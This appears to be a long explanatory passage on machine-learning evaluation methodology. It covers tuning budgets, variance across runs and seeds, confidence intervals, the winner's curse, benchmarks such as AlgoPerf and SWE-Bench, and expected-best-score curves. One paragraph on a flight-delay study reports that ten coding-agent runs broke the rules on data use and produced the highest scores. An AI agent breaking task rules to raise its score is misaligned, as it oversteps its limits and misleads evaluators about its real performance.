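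The tuning budget can also change how methods rank. Teja S and colleagues ran large random searches on nine tasks and used the stored results to calculate the expected best score at each budget. They compared tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters with tuning only its learning rate. On the classification tasks, tuning only the learning rate gave better average results up to a budget of 16 trials. With more trials, tuning everything did better on three of the datasets. Averaged over all nine tasks, tuning only the learning rate was still 2 to 3% better at the largest budgets.

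Choi and colleagues needed only 10 to 100 trials for the more general optimizer to match or beat its special cases, and in retrospect they thought fewer than 20 would often have been enough. But they had already narrowed the search space for each task, and much of the work went into preliminary runs that the trial budget did not include. Both groups can be right, because full tuning works better for someone who knows roughly where to look, while someone facing a new problem with a small budget does better to tune one number.

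### Can tuning support any conclusion?

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, turn these reversals into a general argument against trusting tuned comparisons. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can search every possible setting, so researchers pick a region, meaning which hyperparameters to vary and over what range.
2. They decide which method is better by comparing the best results found in that region.
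3. Two regions that both look reasonable can lead to opposite decisions.
4. Significance tests do not warn of this. A test measures the variation between runs in the chosen region, and since nobody draws regions at random, there is no probability to attach to the choice.
5. A procedure that could just as well have supported the opposite conclusion does not give knowledge, even if its conclusion happens to be true.

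A tuned comparison is therefore reliable only if researchers can show that another reasonable search would not have reversed it.

In support of the third premise, Cooper and colleagues reran the VGG-16 experiment and found that the verdict changed in the same way when they added ε to the search. Choi and colleagues count Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two optimizers, so on their view the two findings do not conflict. But most papers say only that "Adam" won or lost. The contradiction arises because that claim leaves out the search space, and the argument is strongest against papers that leave it out too.

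The proposed defence starts from an imaginary adversary, borrowed from Descartes, who has total computing time t, may run any allowed search with any seed, and shows us only the results that suit them. A sceptical researcher concludes that method J beats method K only if the ordinary comparison favours J and the adversary could not have produced an ordinary comparison with the opposite result within time t. This researcher can never reach both that conclusion and its opposite, because concluding that J wins requires that the adversary cannot produce evidence against it, while the opposite conclusion requires that evidence.

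Cooper and colleagues then give a version that people can run. Do K × R random trials, split them into R groups of K, and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it. This is safe if

R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K),

where γ limits how much the allowed searches may differ: no configuration may be more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another. The cost depends heavily on γ. With groups of 10 trials and an adversary who can afford 1,000, γ = 0.1 requires 17 groups, or 170 trials. With γ = 0.5, it takes 122 groups, or 1,220 trials, which is more than the adversary has. The cost grows only with the square root of t, so the defence looks better against larger adversaries.

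The theorem's weak point is its condition on γ. No finite γ relates a search with ε fixed to one with ε varied, so the theorem does not cover the disagreement that motivated it. Researchers must first decide which search region is reasonable. Cooper and colleagues do this with a coarse search, moving the range for ε until performance starts to fall. This is sensible, but it depends on judgment, which the proof cannot replace.

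They tested a looser version on VGG-16 with 200 trials for each of three optimizers. This version repeatedly takes a majority vote among 11 randomly drawn results and accepts a conclusion if a large enough share of the votes agree. SGD did not beat Adam in 79% of votes, and momentum did not in 83%. They could accept both conclusions with a threshold of 75%, only the one about momentum at 80%, and neither at 90%. A researcher can therefore do 600 training runs without reaching a definite conclusion. The near tie was expected because the search used values of ε between 10^10 and 10^12, where Adam behaves almost exactly like momentum.

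### AlgoPerf as a working example

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, applies several of these ideas. Entrants submit an optimizer, and the organizers measure how long it takes to train a set of standard networks to a fixed validation score on identical machines. Entrants may not change the networks. There are two sets of rules.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) set out separate rules for externally tuned and self-tuning entries. For external tuning, each entrant supplies one search space for all tasks, or a list of five configurations. The organizers run five trials per task and record the time of the fastest trial to reach the target. They repeat this five times with different seeds and take the median, so each entry gets 25 runs per task. Self-tuning entries leave no settings for the user to choose. Each gets one trial, also repeated with five seeds,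 and any time it spends adjusting itself counts as training time. The organizers allowed self-tuning entries three times as long and did not expect them to compete with externally tuned ones.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition, which had 18 entries from 10 teams. The organizers tuned a separate baseline, a variant of Adam, for each of the two sets of rules.

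| Rules | Winner | Average gain over the baseline | Computing per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| External tuning | Distributed Shampoo | 28% faster | 3,469 hours |
| Self-tuning | Schedule-Free AdamW | 8% faster | 1,847 hours |

Scoring everything took about 49,000 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Few research groups could pay for that, and the organizers proposed fewer repetitions and shorter time limits. Distributed Shampoo won by doing reasonably well on most of the eight tasks, though it was the fastest on only two. Schedule-Free AdamW was the only self-tuning entry to beat its baseline. On the seven tasks that both could train, it was about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline, which had five tries at each task.

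AlgoPerf does not limit the work entrants do before they submit, so they can spend months refining their search space for the known tasks. To discourage spaces that suit only those tasks, the organizers tested each entry on altered versions of six of them. Leaving out the altered versions changed the order of only two entries, and the organizers suggested dropping them because they took so much compute. AlgoPerf measures time to a validation score and has no separate test set, so it shows how fast an optimizer trains but gives little evidence of accuracy on new data.

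A second round, under the self-tuning rules only, shows how easily tuning can be mistaken for a new idea. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) scored 13 entries on nine tasks. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, and an entry using AdEMAMix came second. AdEMAMix adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, a standard version of Adam. But the entry phased in this average over 500,000 steps, and none of the tasks ran for much more than 113,000. The average therefore had little influence, and the entry was essentially well-tuned AdamW. An entry that really used the new average came twelfth.

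The organizers also separated the effect of tuning from that of software for Muon, a newer optimizer with two entries. The weaker entry scored 0.28. Moving it to the better software raised the score to 0.31, and switching to the other entry's hyperparameters raised it to 0.42. Readers can look in any paper for a similar test, which keeps the algorithm fixed, changes only the settings, and measures how much of the gain remains.

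### Do equal budgets favour simple methods?

A common objection is that giving every method the same number of trials handicaps methods with many hyperparameters. Suppose that a good result needs each hyperparameter to fall in the right fifth of its range. Twenty random trials find such a configuration 99% of the time with one hyperparameter, 56% with two and 15% with three.

Lucic and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but consider it fair, because people who use a method face the same search. Kasimbeg and colleagues likewise write that it is unavoidable in practice. *DeepOBS* (2019), an earlier optimizer benchmark, argues that equal computing budgets matter most when methods differ in their number of hyperparameters, because without them the more complicated method would get extra computing.

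The number of hyperparameters is also a poor guide to how hard a method is to tune. In the second AlgoPerf round, the organizers ran 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on all nine tasks. A score of 1 in the table means the optimizer reached the target just as its time ran out, and higher scores mean it got there faster.

| Optimizer | Hyperparameters searched | Best configuration for each task | Best single configuration for all tasks | Configurations that failed |
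|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 1.51 | 0.99 | 70% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 1% |
| Muon | 5 | 1.97 | 0.93 | 71% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 1.40 | 0.58 | 85% |

DiLoCo has one more hyperparameter than NAdamW, yet it gave the best results with up to five trials because almost any DiLoCo configuration works tolerably. With more trials, NAdamW and Muon did better. Muon is clearly the best when it can be tuned for each task, but NAdamW is slightly ahead when one setting has to be used for every task.

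The inventor of a complicated method can also reduce the handicap by fixing most of its hyperparameters at good defaults. Adam has four hyperparameters, and in the tests by Teja S and colleagues it did best on small budgets with three of them fixed. A method without good defaults is harder to use, so it is fair that an equal budget puts it at a disadvantage.

The objection is stronger when the question is how well a method can perform at its best, which may matter to a company that will spend heavily on tuning one model. Twenty trials provide little evidence about that. Researchers can address this by giving every method a larger budget, or by reporting results at several budgets, rather than by giving extra trials only to the complicated method.

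## Measuring how much a result varies

Even when two methods are tuned with equal budgets and scored on an untouched test set, their scores will differ a little by chance. If one scores 81.0% and the other 80.4%, the 0.6-point gap suggests that the first is better only if repeating the work would change the scores by less than that. Researchers need to know what can vary between repetitions and how much each source of variation changes the score.

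### What changes between runs

Bouthillier and colleagues measured each source of variation separately on five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, labelling the pixels of photographs, two GLUE language tasks with BERT, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they held every other random choice fixed, trained 200 times and recorded the spread of the test scores. For tuning, they ran 20 separate searches of up to 200 trials with each search method.

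Changing the random split of the data affected the scores most. Changing the starting weights usually produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. Rerunning the tuning produced, on average, about as much variance as changing the starting weights. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so half the variance means about 70% of the standard deviation.) Most deep learning papers that repeat their experiments change only the starting weights between runs, so they miss the largest source of variance.

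The data split matters so much mainly because test sets are small. If a model has probability p of being right on each of n independent test examples, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). On the three classification tasks, this formula gave close to the spread that Bouthillier and colleagues saw when they resampled the data.

Language models add another source of variation because they usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same trained model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The evaluation seed, which is separate from the training seed, controls these picks. Results can also vary with hardware. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on five computing clusters. Accuracy on a 30-question mathematics exam differed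 by up to 8 percentage points between clusters, even after averaging over several seeds.

An error bar covers only the sources that the researchers allowed to vary.

| How researchers get the error bar | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the formula above to one run of one trained model | Choice of test examples, the model's sampled answers | Training seed, training data, tuning run |
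| Ask one trained model the same questions repeatedly | The model's sampled answers | Choice of test examples, everything in training |
| Retrain with new seeds on one fixed split | Starting weights, order of the data | Choice of training and test examples, tuning run |
| Retrain on a new split each time with the same hyperparameters | Seeds and data | Tuning run |
| Split, tune and train afresh each time | All of the above | Choice of dataset and search space |

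In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks building new training data because scores on a 1,000-question test hardly improved. The usual error bar for a test of that size was ±3.4 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs. When they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had been trying to explain. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, though an estimate from three runs is so rough that the true value could be half as large or several times larger.

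### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Papers print three different quantities after the ± sign, often without saying which one they mean.

The standard deviation, s, measures how far a single run typically falls from the average. Adding runs makes s more reliable but does not tend to make it smaller. The standard error, s/√n, measures how far the average of n runs typically falls from the true average, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true average. It usually extends about two standard errors either side of the average, and further when there are few runs, because s is then uncertain.

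Suppose the runs average 80% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| Runs | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 78.8 to 81.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 79.6 to 80.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 79.9 to 80.1 |

Someone who will train the model once needs the standard deviation, because it describes the range of results they might get. Someone who wants to know which of two methods is better on average needs a confidence interval for the difference. Checking whether the two methods' own intervals overlap can mislead, because they can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. For example, if a second method averages 80.5% over ten runs with the same spread, its interval starts at 80.1% and overlaps the first method's, which ends at 80.4%. The interval for the difference runs from about 0.03 to 0.97 points.

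### Why an error bar does not rescue a selected winner

An error bar is centred on the measured score, so if the researchers picked that score for being high, the whole bar is too high. Suppose again that 20 equally good configurations are each scored once, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the researchers report the best score with a 95% interval of ±0.98 points. That interval contains the true value only if none of the 20 scores is more than 0.98 points too high, which has a probability of 0.975^20, or 60%. With 100 configurations, the probability falls to 8%.

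Running each configuration ten times and choosing the best average reduces the bias from 0.93 points to 0.30, but the interval narrows in the same proportion, so it still contains the true value 60% of the time.

The interval becomes valid again only if researchers test the winner on data not used to choose it. Rerunning it with new seeds is not enough, because a configuration that happens to suit the validation examples keeps that advantage.

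### Reinforcement learning and the habit of five runs

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, ran into these problems early because their results vary so much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated robot run, using the same settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed with a p-value of 0.0016. Five runs can therefore mislead badly, but we can't tell from one example how often they do.

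Henderson and colleagues also criticized papers that averaged only their best few runs. This practice raises the reported score and shrinks its error bar. If scores are normally distributed, the best five of ten runs average 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean, and the spread among those five is nearly 40% smaller than the true spread.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games, for which most papers had used three or five runs. They then drew small groups from the 100 runs to imitate the published experiments. Papers in this area usually reported the median score across games, which took 50 to 100 runs to estimate reliably. The median from a few runs was also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, moving from 5 runs to 100 shifted the expected median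 by 0.03, over a third of SPR's average improvement over a competing algorithm.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended publishing confidence intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores, which varies less from one set of runs to another. They also found that some papers had reported something close to the maximum score over evaluations and compared it with rivals' final scores. CURL had appeared to beat another algorithm, DER, in this way. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's published result.

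Confidence intervals then became common, and some authors began to treat them as if they showed the spread between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that an interval around an average can be very narrow while individual runs differ enormously. They ran two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. The standard deviation can also mislead, because it describes a distribution well only when that distribution is roughly bell-shaped, and only about 32% of their results passed a test for that. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of one algorithm's runs failed and scored near zero, but the range of one standard deviation either side of the mean did not include those scores.

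One suggested measure is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a share of the range of possible scores. It shows failures that a standard deviation can hide, but it needs many runs. With only five, the 5th percentile is close to the score of the worst run.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Bouthillier and colleagues propose comparing two methods by the probability that one beats the other in a single repetition, written P(A > B). This probability is 0.5 if the methods are equally good. They recommend claiming that A is better only if the data rule out 0.5 and are compatible with a value above 0.75. They chose 0.75 because it separated ordinary fluctuations from typical published improvements on their five tasks. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, 0.75 corresponds to an average advantage of about 0.95 standard deviations.

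To find how many runs this takes, they use a formula that the statistician Gottfried Noether published in 1987:

N ≥ [(z(1−α) − z(β)) / (√6 · (½ − γ))]².

Here γ is the threshold, α is the accepted rate of false alarms, β is the accepted rate of missed improvements, and z(q) is the value below which a fraction q of a standard normal distribution falls. With α = β = 0.05, the numerator is 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29. With γ = 0.75, the denominator is 0.61 (the sign disappears when squared). The squared ratio is 28.9, so each method needs 29 runs. Smaller advantages require many more, as a threshold of 0.6 takes 181 runs of each method and 0.55 takes over 700.

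Bouthillier and colleagues also advise pairing the runs. Both methods get the same 29 data splits, and the same seeds where that makes sense, so a hard split lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. However, Noether's formula assumes a test that compares every run of A with every run of B, while Bouthillier and colleagues estimate P(A > B) by counting wins within pairs. The matching formula for counting wins has 4 in place of 6 and gives 44 pairs. Pairing makes up for some of this gap by making each comparison less noisy, so 29 is a reasonable target but doesn't guarantee the stated error rates.

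In simulations where the right answer was known, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of the real improvements and gave false alarms about 10% of the time. The proposed criterion, applied to 50 runs of each method, missed about 30% and gave false alarms about 5% of the time.

Reimers and Gurevych's two definitions of "beats", the probability of winning and the average score, can also favour different methods. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) fine-tuned BERT and another language model, XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 restaurant and shop reviews at a time. XLM-RoBERTa won about 70% to 85% of comparisons on a single split, but it sometimes failed to learn and scored very badly, so BERT had the slightly higher average. XLM-RoBERTa is the better choice for a user who can train several times and discard the failures, but someone who has to accept the result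 of a single run may prefer BERT.

### Getting more out of each tuning run

Ideally, researchers would repeat the tuning along with everything else, but k repetitions of a search with T trials need about k × T training runs. Tuning once and retraining k times with the same hyperparameters needs only about k + T. For 100 repetitions, the first approach took Bouthillier and colleagues 1,070 hours and the second took 21.

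The saving has a price. All the cheap repetitions share one tuning run, so their errors are correlated. If each has variance V and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV.

As k grows, the first term shrinks to zero but the second approaches ρV, so beyond some point more repetitions barely help. Changing more of the random choices between repetitions lowers ρ and takes no extra computing. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the starting weights, the average of any number of repetitions was no more precise than the average of two full repetitions with separate tuning, even on the task where this worked best. When they also changed the data split and every other random choice except the tuning run, the average became as precise as that of 2 to 100 full repetitions, depending on the task.

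Eve and colleagues found that repeated splitting keeps reducing evaluation noise well beyond five splits. One reason people stop at five is an old approximation that takes the correlation between splits to equal the share of data in the test set. With 20% of the data for testing, it implies that five splits bring the variance within a factor of two of its minimum. In simulations, 200 random splits reduced the noise as much as a single test set about 5 times larger would for a simple linear method, and 15 times larger for a less stable one. On real image and text data, 20 splits reduced it as much as a test set up to about 11 times larger would.

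Their analysis also shows why retraining on one fixed split is a poor substitute. Retraining averages out errors that change with the random state, but not the errors that every version makes because the test examples happen to be hard. If a method has no randomness, retraining it on the same split gives the same result every time.

Because more splits are not worth the computing for every method, Eve and colleagues suggest measuring, after three to five splits, how similar the different models' errors are on the test examples they share. If the errors are very similar, further splits will add little. Repeated splitting made it easier to rank two methods correctly, but a significance test within one cross-validation run detected the differences much less often, and more splits did not fix that.

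### Language models and agents

Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests of small reasoning models show how much depends on what an error bar covers. Several groups had taken R1-Distill, a model with 1.5 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained it further with reinforcement learning, and reported gains on AIME, an American school mathematics exam. The 2024 exam has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models under identical conditions with ten evaluation seeds, which they consider the minimum for tests this small. The standard errors in the table are calculated from the standard deviations they report.

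| Model | 2024 exam | Gain (standard error) | 2025 exam | Gain (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7% | | 22.3% | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 0.2 (2.4) | 21.3% | −1.0 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 6.0 (2.3) | 24.0% | 1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 7.6 (2.0) | 27.0% | 4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 8.3 (2.6) | 30.3% | 8.0 (2.1) |

They conclude that most of the variants do not improve meaningfully on R1-Distill, with DeepScaleR as the exception. They argue partly that the gains on the 2024 exam fall within the range of R1-Distill's own scores across seeds, but this compares an average with the spread of single runs. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on the 2024 exam is too large, relative to its standard error, to be explained by randomness in the sampled answers. The 2025 exam, where most of that gain disappeared, is better evidence for their conclusion. Repeating the evaluation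 ten times measured only how the models' scores vary on those 30 questions, so it could not show how they would do on new ones.

Agents' scores also vary between runs, even on larger benchmarks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two scaffolds (the programs that control an agent) on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems to fix. They ran each model in each scaffold ten times at each of two temperatures, which set how randomly a model picks its words, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten runs with the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up.

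Results still varied with the temperature set to 0, which should make the model always choose its most likely token, because rounding and the way servers group requests slightly change the calculation. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then searched for a particular piece of code, put its repair in the wrong place, and failed. The other looked through the project more widely and succeeded.

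Their standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. They used these to calculate how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the 5% significance level. The usual formula is n = 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · s/Δ)², where s is the standard deviation and Δ is the improvement. Halving Δ quadruples the number of runs, so with s = 1.5, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36.

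Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in more depth. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked the agents to improve it. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each and scored every result on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score was AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. The test set was too large for sampling noise to explain this, and retraining a delivered program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so the spread came almost entirely from what the agents did.

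When two combinations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. Replacing one model with a larger one from the same family raised the score by 0.0091 on average. With 156 runs of each model, that difference is 7.1 standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation, and the smaller model won 28% of the time when each model was run once.

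A few runs were still useful for improving the program. Keeping the best of three attempts, judged on separate data, raised the typical score by 0.0081. But ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data they could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected any run that broke the rules before choosing the best. They also scored the programs on flights from the following year and found that only a third of the improvement over the original program remained, which more runs on the first year's flights could not have shown.

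### Models that researchers can train only once

Twenty-nine training runs are infeasible for the largest models and take a lot of compute even for much smaller ones. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five runs on the full set of Atari games would take over 1,000 days of GPU time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest effect and about 40 to confirm a smaller one, but they did not have the resources for either.

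Researchers can measure several sources of variation with little compute because they don't need to train any models. They can estimate the variation from the choice of test examples using only the stored answers. For one model, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. For two models, researchers can resample the questions and recalculate the difference in accuracy each time. To measure the variation from sampling a model's answers, they need only repeat the evaluation, which takes far less compute than training, though the amount isn't negligible for agents.

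Repeated runs let researchers separate the variation caused by an agent's randomness from the variation caused by the choice of problems. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the 500 problems on average. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points for a single run, which covers both sources. The ten repeated runs, which all used the same problems, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Subtracting the variances (2.1² − 1.5²) and taking the square root gives about 1.5 points for the choice of problems, which more runs on the same 500 cannot reduce. Much of this variation cancels when two agents attempt the same problems, but nine runs of each can only show which is better on those problems.

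Bouthillier and colleagues say that their framework does not apply to models that the user cannot retrain, where only the test data can vary. The effect of the training run then remains unmeasured. Varying the test data is enough for choosing between two finished models, but a claim that a new training method is better rests on one run of each.

Researchers can estimate the missing spread by repeating only the last stage of training, which takes less compute, or by training a much smaller version several times. Repeated fine-tuning probably understates the spread, as with Picard's ImageNet runs, and a small model may be more or less stable than a large one. Even so, a rough estimate is better than assuming the spread is zero. If s is the run-to-run standard deviation, two single runs have to differ by about 2.8s for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. For the standard deviation of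 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured, the gap would have to be about 12 points.

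## Reporting the whole search and not only its winner

A results table gives each method's best score but not how many trials it took to find, and the ranking of two methods can depend on that number. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019) proposed publishing a curve that shows the expected best score of a random search for each number of trials up to the tuning budget. Drawing the curve takes no extra training because it needs only the scores from a single search.

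### Turning one search into a curve

Suppose a random search has run B trials. We want the expected best score of n trials, where n is at most B. In random search the trials are independent draws from one distribution of scores, so the best of n is at most v only if all n scores are at most v:

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)^n,

where V is the score of a single random trial. The formula for the winner's curse began with the same step and then assumed a normal distribution. Here nobody has to assume a shape, because the B observed scores stand in for the distribution. Sort them from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_B. A share i/B of the scores is at or below v_i, so the best of n equals v_i with probability (i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n. The expected best score is

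E(n) = Σ v_i · [(i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n].

For n = 1, every score has the same weight, so E(1) is the plain average. As n grows, the top score gets more of the weight, but the curve never rises above that score.

For example, method A has validation scores of 70, 72, 75, 76 and 80 in five trials, and method B has 74, 75, 75, 76 and 76. For two trials the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so A's expected best score is (70 + 3×72 + 5×75 + 7×76 + 9×80)/25 = 76.5. The last two columns use a different way of drawing the trials, explained below.

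| Trials | A | B | A, no trial drawn twice | B, no trial drawn twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 76.5 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 75.8 | 78.3 | 75.9 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 75.9 | 80.0 | 76.0 |

Someone who can run only one trial should choose B, and someone who can run two or more should choose A. Readers could not see this from the usual table, which would list only 80 and 76. The same weights also give the standard deviation of the best score. For two trials it is 3.0 points for A and 0.6 for B, so A is still riskier for a small search.

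### Comparisons that change with the budget

Dodge and colleagues drew such curves for several published comparisons. In the comparison already described, logistic regression beat a small neural network when the budget was fewer than ten trials. Its advantage is larger when the budget is measured in computing time. One trial took 39 seconds on a GPU for the network and 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression, so ten trials of the network take about as long as 250 of logistic regression.

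Dodge and colleagues also compared ways of using ELMo, a language model whose word representations other models can reuse. An earlier paper had found that keeping ELMo's weights frozen worked better than fine-tuning them for each task. When classifying sentences as positive or negative, they found the same for budgets between about 6 hours and a day. Fine-tuning was better with a budget of ten days, and with less than two hours, using GloVe instead, a simpler set of word representations, was best. An average trial took nearly two hours with frozen ELMo and 27 minutes with GloVe.

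They also used the curves to estimate the unreported tuning behind earlier results. A 2018 paper had compared four models on SciTail, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and concluded that its new model was the best. The expected best score reached the published one after 2 trials for the simplest baseline and after 20 for the new model, which suggests that the baseline had received much less tuning. With larger tuning budgets, all four models scored well above their published results, and the best model depended on the budget, though the three neural models were close. For BiDAF, a widely used model for answering questions about a text, matching the published score took 55 trials and 18 days of GPU time.

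These are rough estimates. The original authors probably tuned by hand, and Dodge and colleagues had to choose the search spaces themselves.

A more recent case concerns samplers, the rules for picking a language model's next word from the probabilities it computes. A 2024 paper reported that a new sampler, min-p, beat the usual ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using nine language models, 31 temperatures and six values of any further setting a sampler had. For every N from 1 to 100, they drew N settings per sampler at random, took the best score, and averaged over 150 repetitions. At equal N, min-p was largely indistinguishable from its rivals. With a different prompt format, min-p came out ahead for two models. Another evaluation in the 2024 paper covered about twice as many settings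 for min-p as for one rival and about ten times as many as for the other.

Enough trials to find a good configuration may be too few to rank the methods. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 trials for each pairing of algorithm and dataset in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, which studies programs that learn to act from recorded behaviour. On tasks with continuous movements, such as controlling a robot arm, most of the gain in the best score came in the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms kept changing after that. On Atari games, the ranking settled after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

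They also compared two ways to use a budget, trying more configurations or repeating one with new seeds. Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 pairings. But among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. So it makes sense to search widely first and repeat runs once the search has narrowed.

### Bias in the estimate

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula for E(n) gives too low a value on average for any n above 1. The formula assumes that the n trials are drawn with replacement, so the same trial can be drawn twice, which adds nothing to the search. In the example, one fifth of the pairs are one trial drawn twice. For method A, those pairs average 74.6 and the other pairs average 77.0, for an overall average of 76.5.

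They correct the bias by drawing without replacement. The weight of v_i becomes C(i−1, n−1)/C(B, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For two of A's five trials, the weights are 0, 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and 4/10, and the estimate is 77.0. The correction raises A's estimate much more than B's because A's scores are more spread out. The original formula therefore disadvantages methods that are hard to tune.

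To test whether this could mislead anyone, Tang and colleagues simulated 25-trial searches from distributions they had fitted to real document classification results. The LSTM was truly the better model with 20 or more trials, but on average the original formula ranked a simpler network higher. They also found that confidence intervals made by resampling the trials, a common way to add error bars to these curves, are too narrow. In a 50-trial search, the nominal 95% interval for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

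Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), who had proposed the curve, replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They accepted the proof but argued that bias is only part of the error, because an estimate can be right on average and still vary a lot from one search to the next. In simulations with 30 trials, the unbiased estimate varied most, and the original had the lowest mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. A third formula, which gives repeated draws even more weight (and an estimate of 76.2 for A in the example), varied least but was the most biased.

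They then ran 100 real trials each of a neural network and a simpler linear model, and repeatedly drew 15 to 30 trials of each to imitate an ordinary study. The unbiased estimate led to the wrong choice of model more often than the two biased estimates did. But they had set n equal to B, which makes the unbiased estimate the highest score found, so their result also counts against the usual practice of comparing only the best scores.

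Both sides have a point, but researchers can avoid most of the dispute by running more trials than the largest n they plot. With 100 trials, the three curves looked almost the same.

### What the curve leaves out

A budget curve describes one search space. Wider ranges usually lower the curve at small budgets, because more of the random configurations are bad, and a range that leaves out the good values lowers the whole curve. The formula also requires independent random trials. If an optimizer or a person chose each configuration after seeing earlier scores, the trials are not interchangeable, and learning what a shorter search would find requires running several searches. The curve does not predict results beyond B trials.

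The curve shows validation scores, so it includes the winner's curse and will rise even for a method whose hyperparameters make no difference. Researchers who also have a test score for every trial can correct this by applying the weights from the validation ranking to the test scores. The result is the average test score of the configuration that n trials would have selected.

Plotting two methods against the same number of trials is still an unfair comparison if one has a better search space. When the budgets differ, Dodge and colleagues advise that if the method with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more would not change the conclusion, but if the method with the larger budget wins, the budget may be the reason.

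### What to disclose

Readers need certain facts about the search to judge it, however its results are summarized. Dodge and colleagues turned these facts into a checklist and counted how many of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference reported each item.

| What to disclose | What readers can do with it | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each hyperparameter | Repeat the search and see whether the best values lie at an edge | 8% |
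| Number of trials | Compare budgets and estimate the winner's curse | 10% |
| Spread of the scores | Judge how typical the winner is | 10% |
| How the authors chose configurations | Decide whether the budget curve applies | 14% |
| Running time | Convert trials into cost | 14% |
| Validation score for each test score | Check a new implementation without using the test set | 24% |
| Best configuration | Retrain the winner | 74% |

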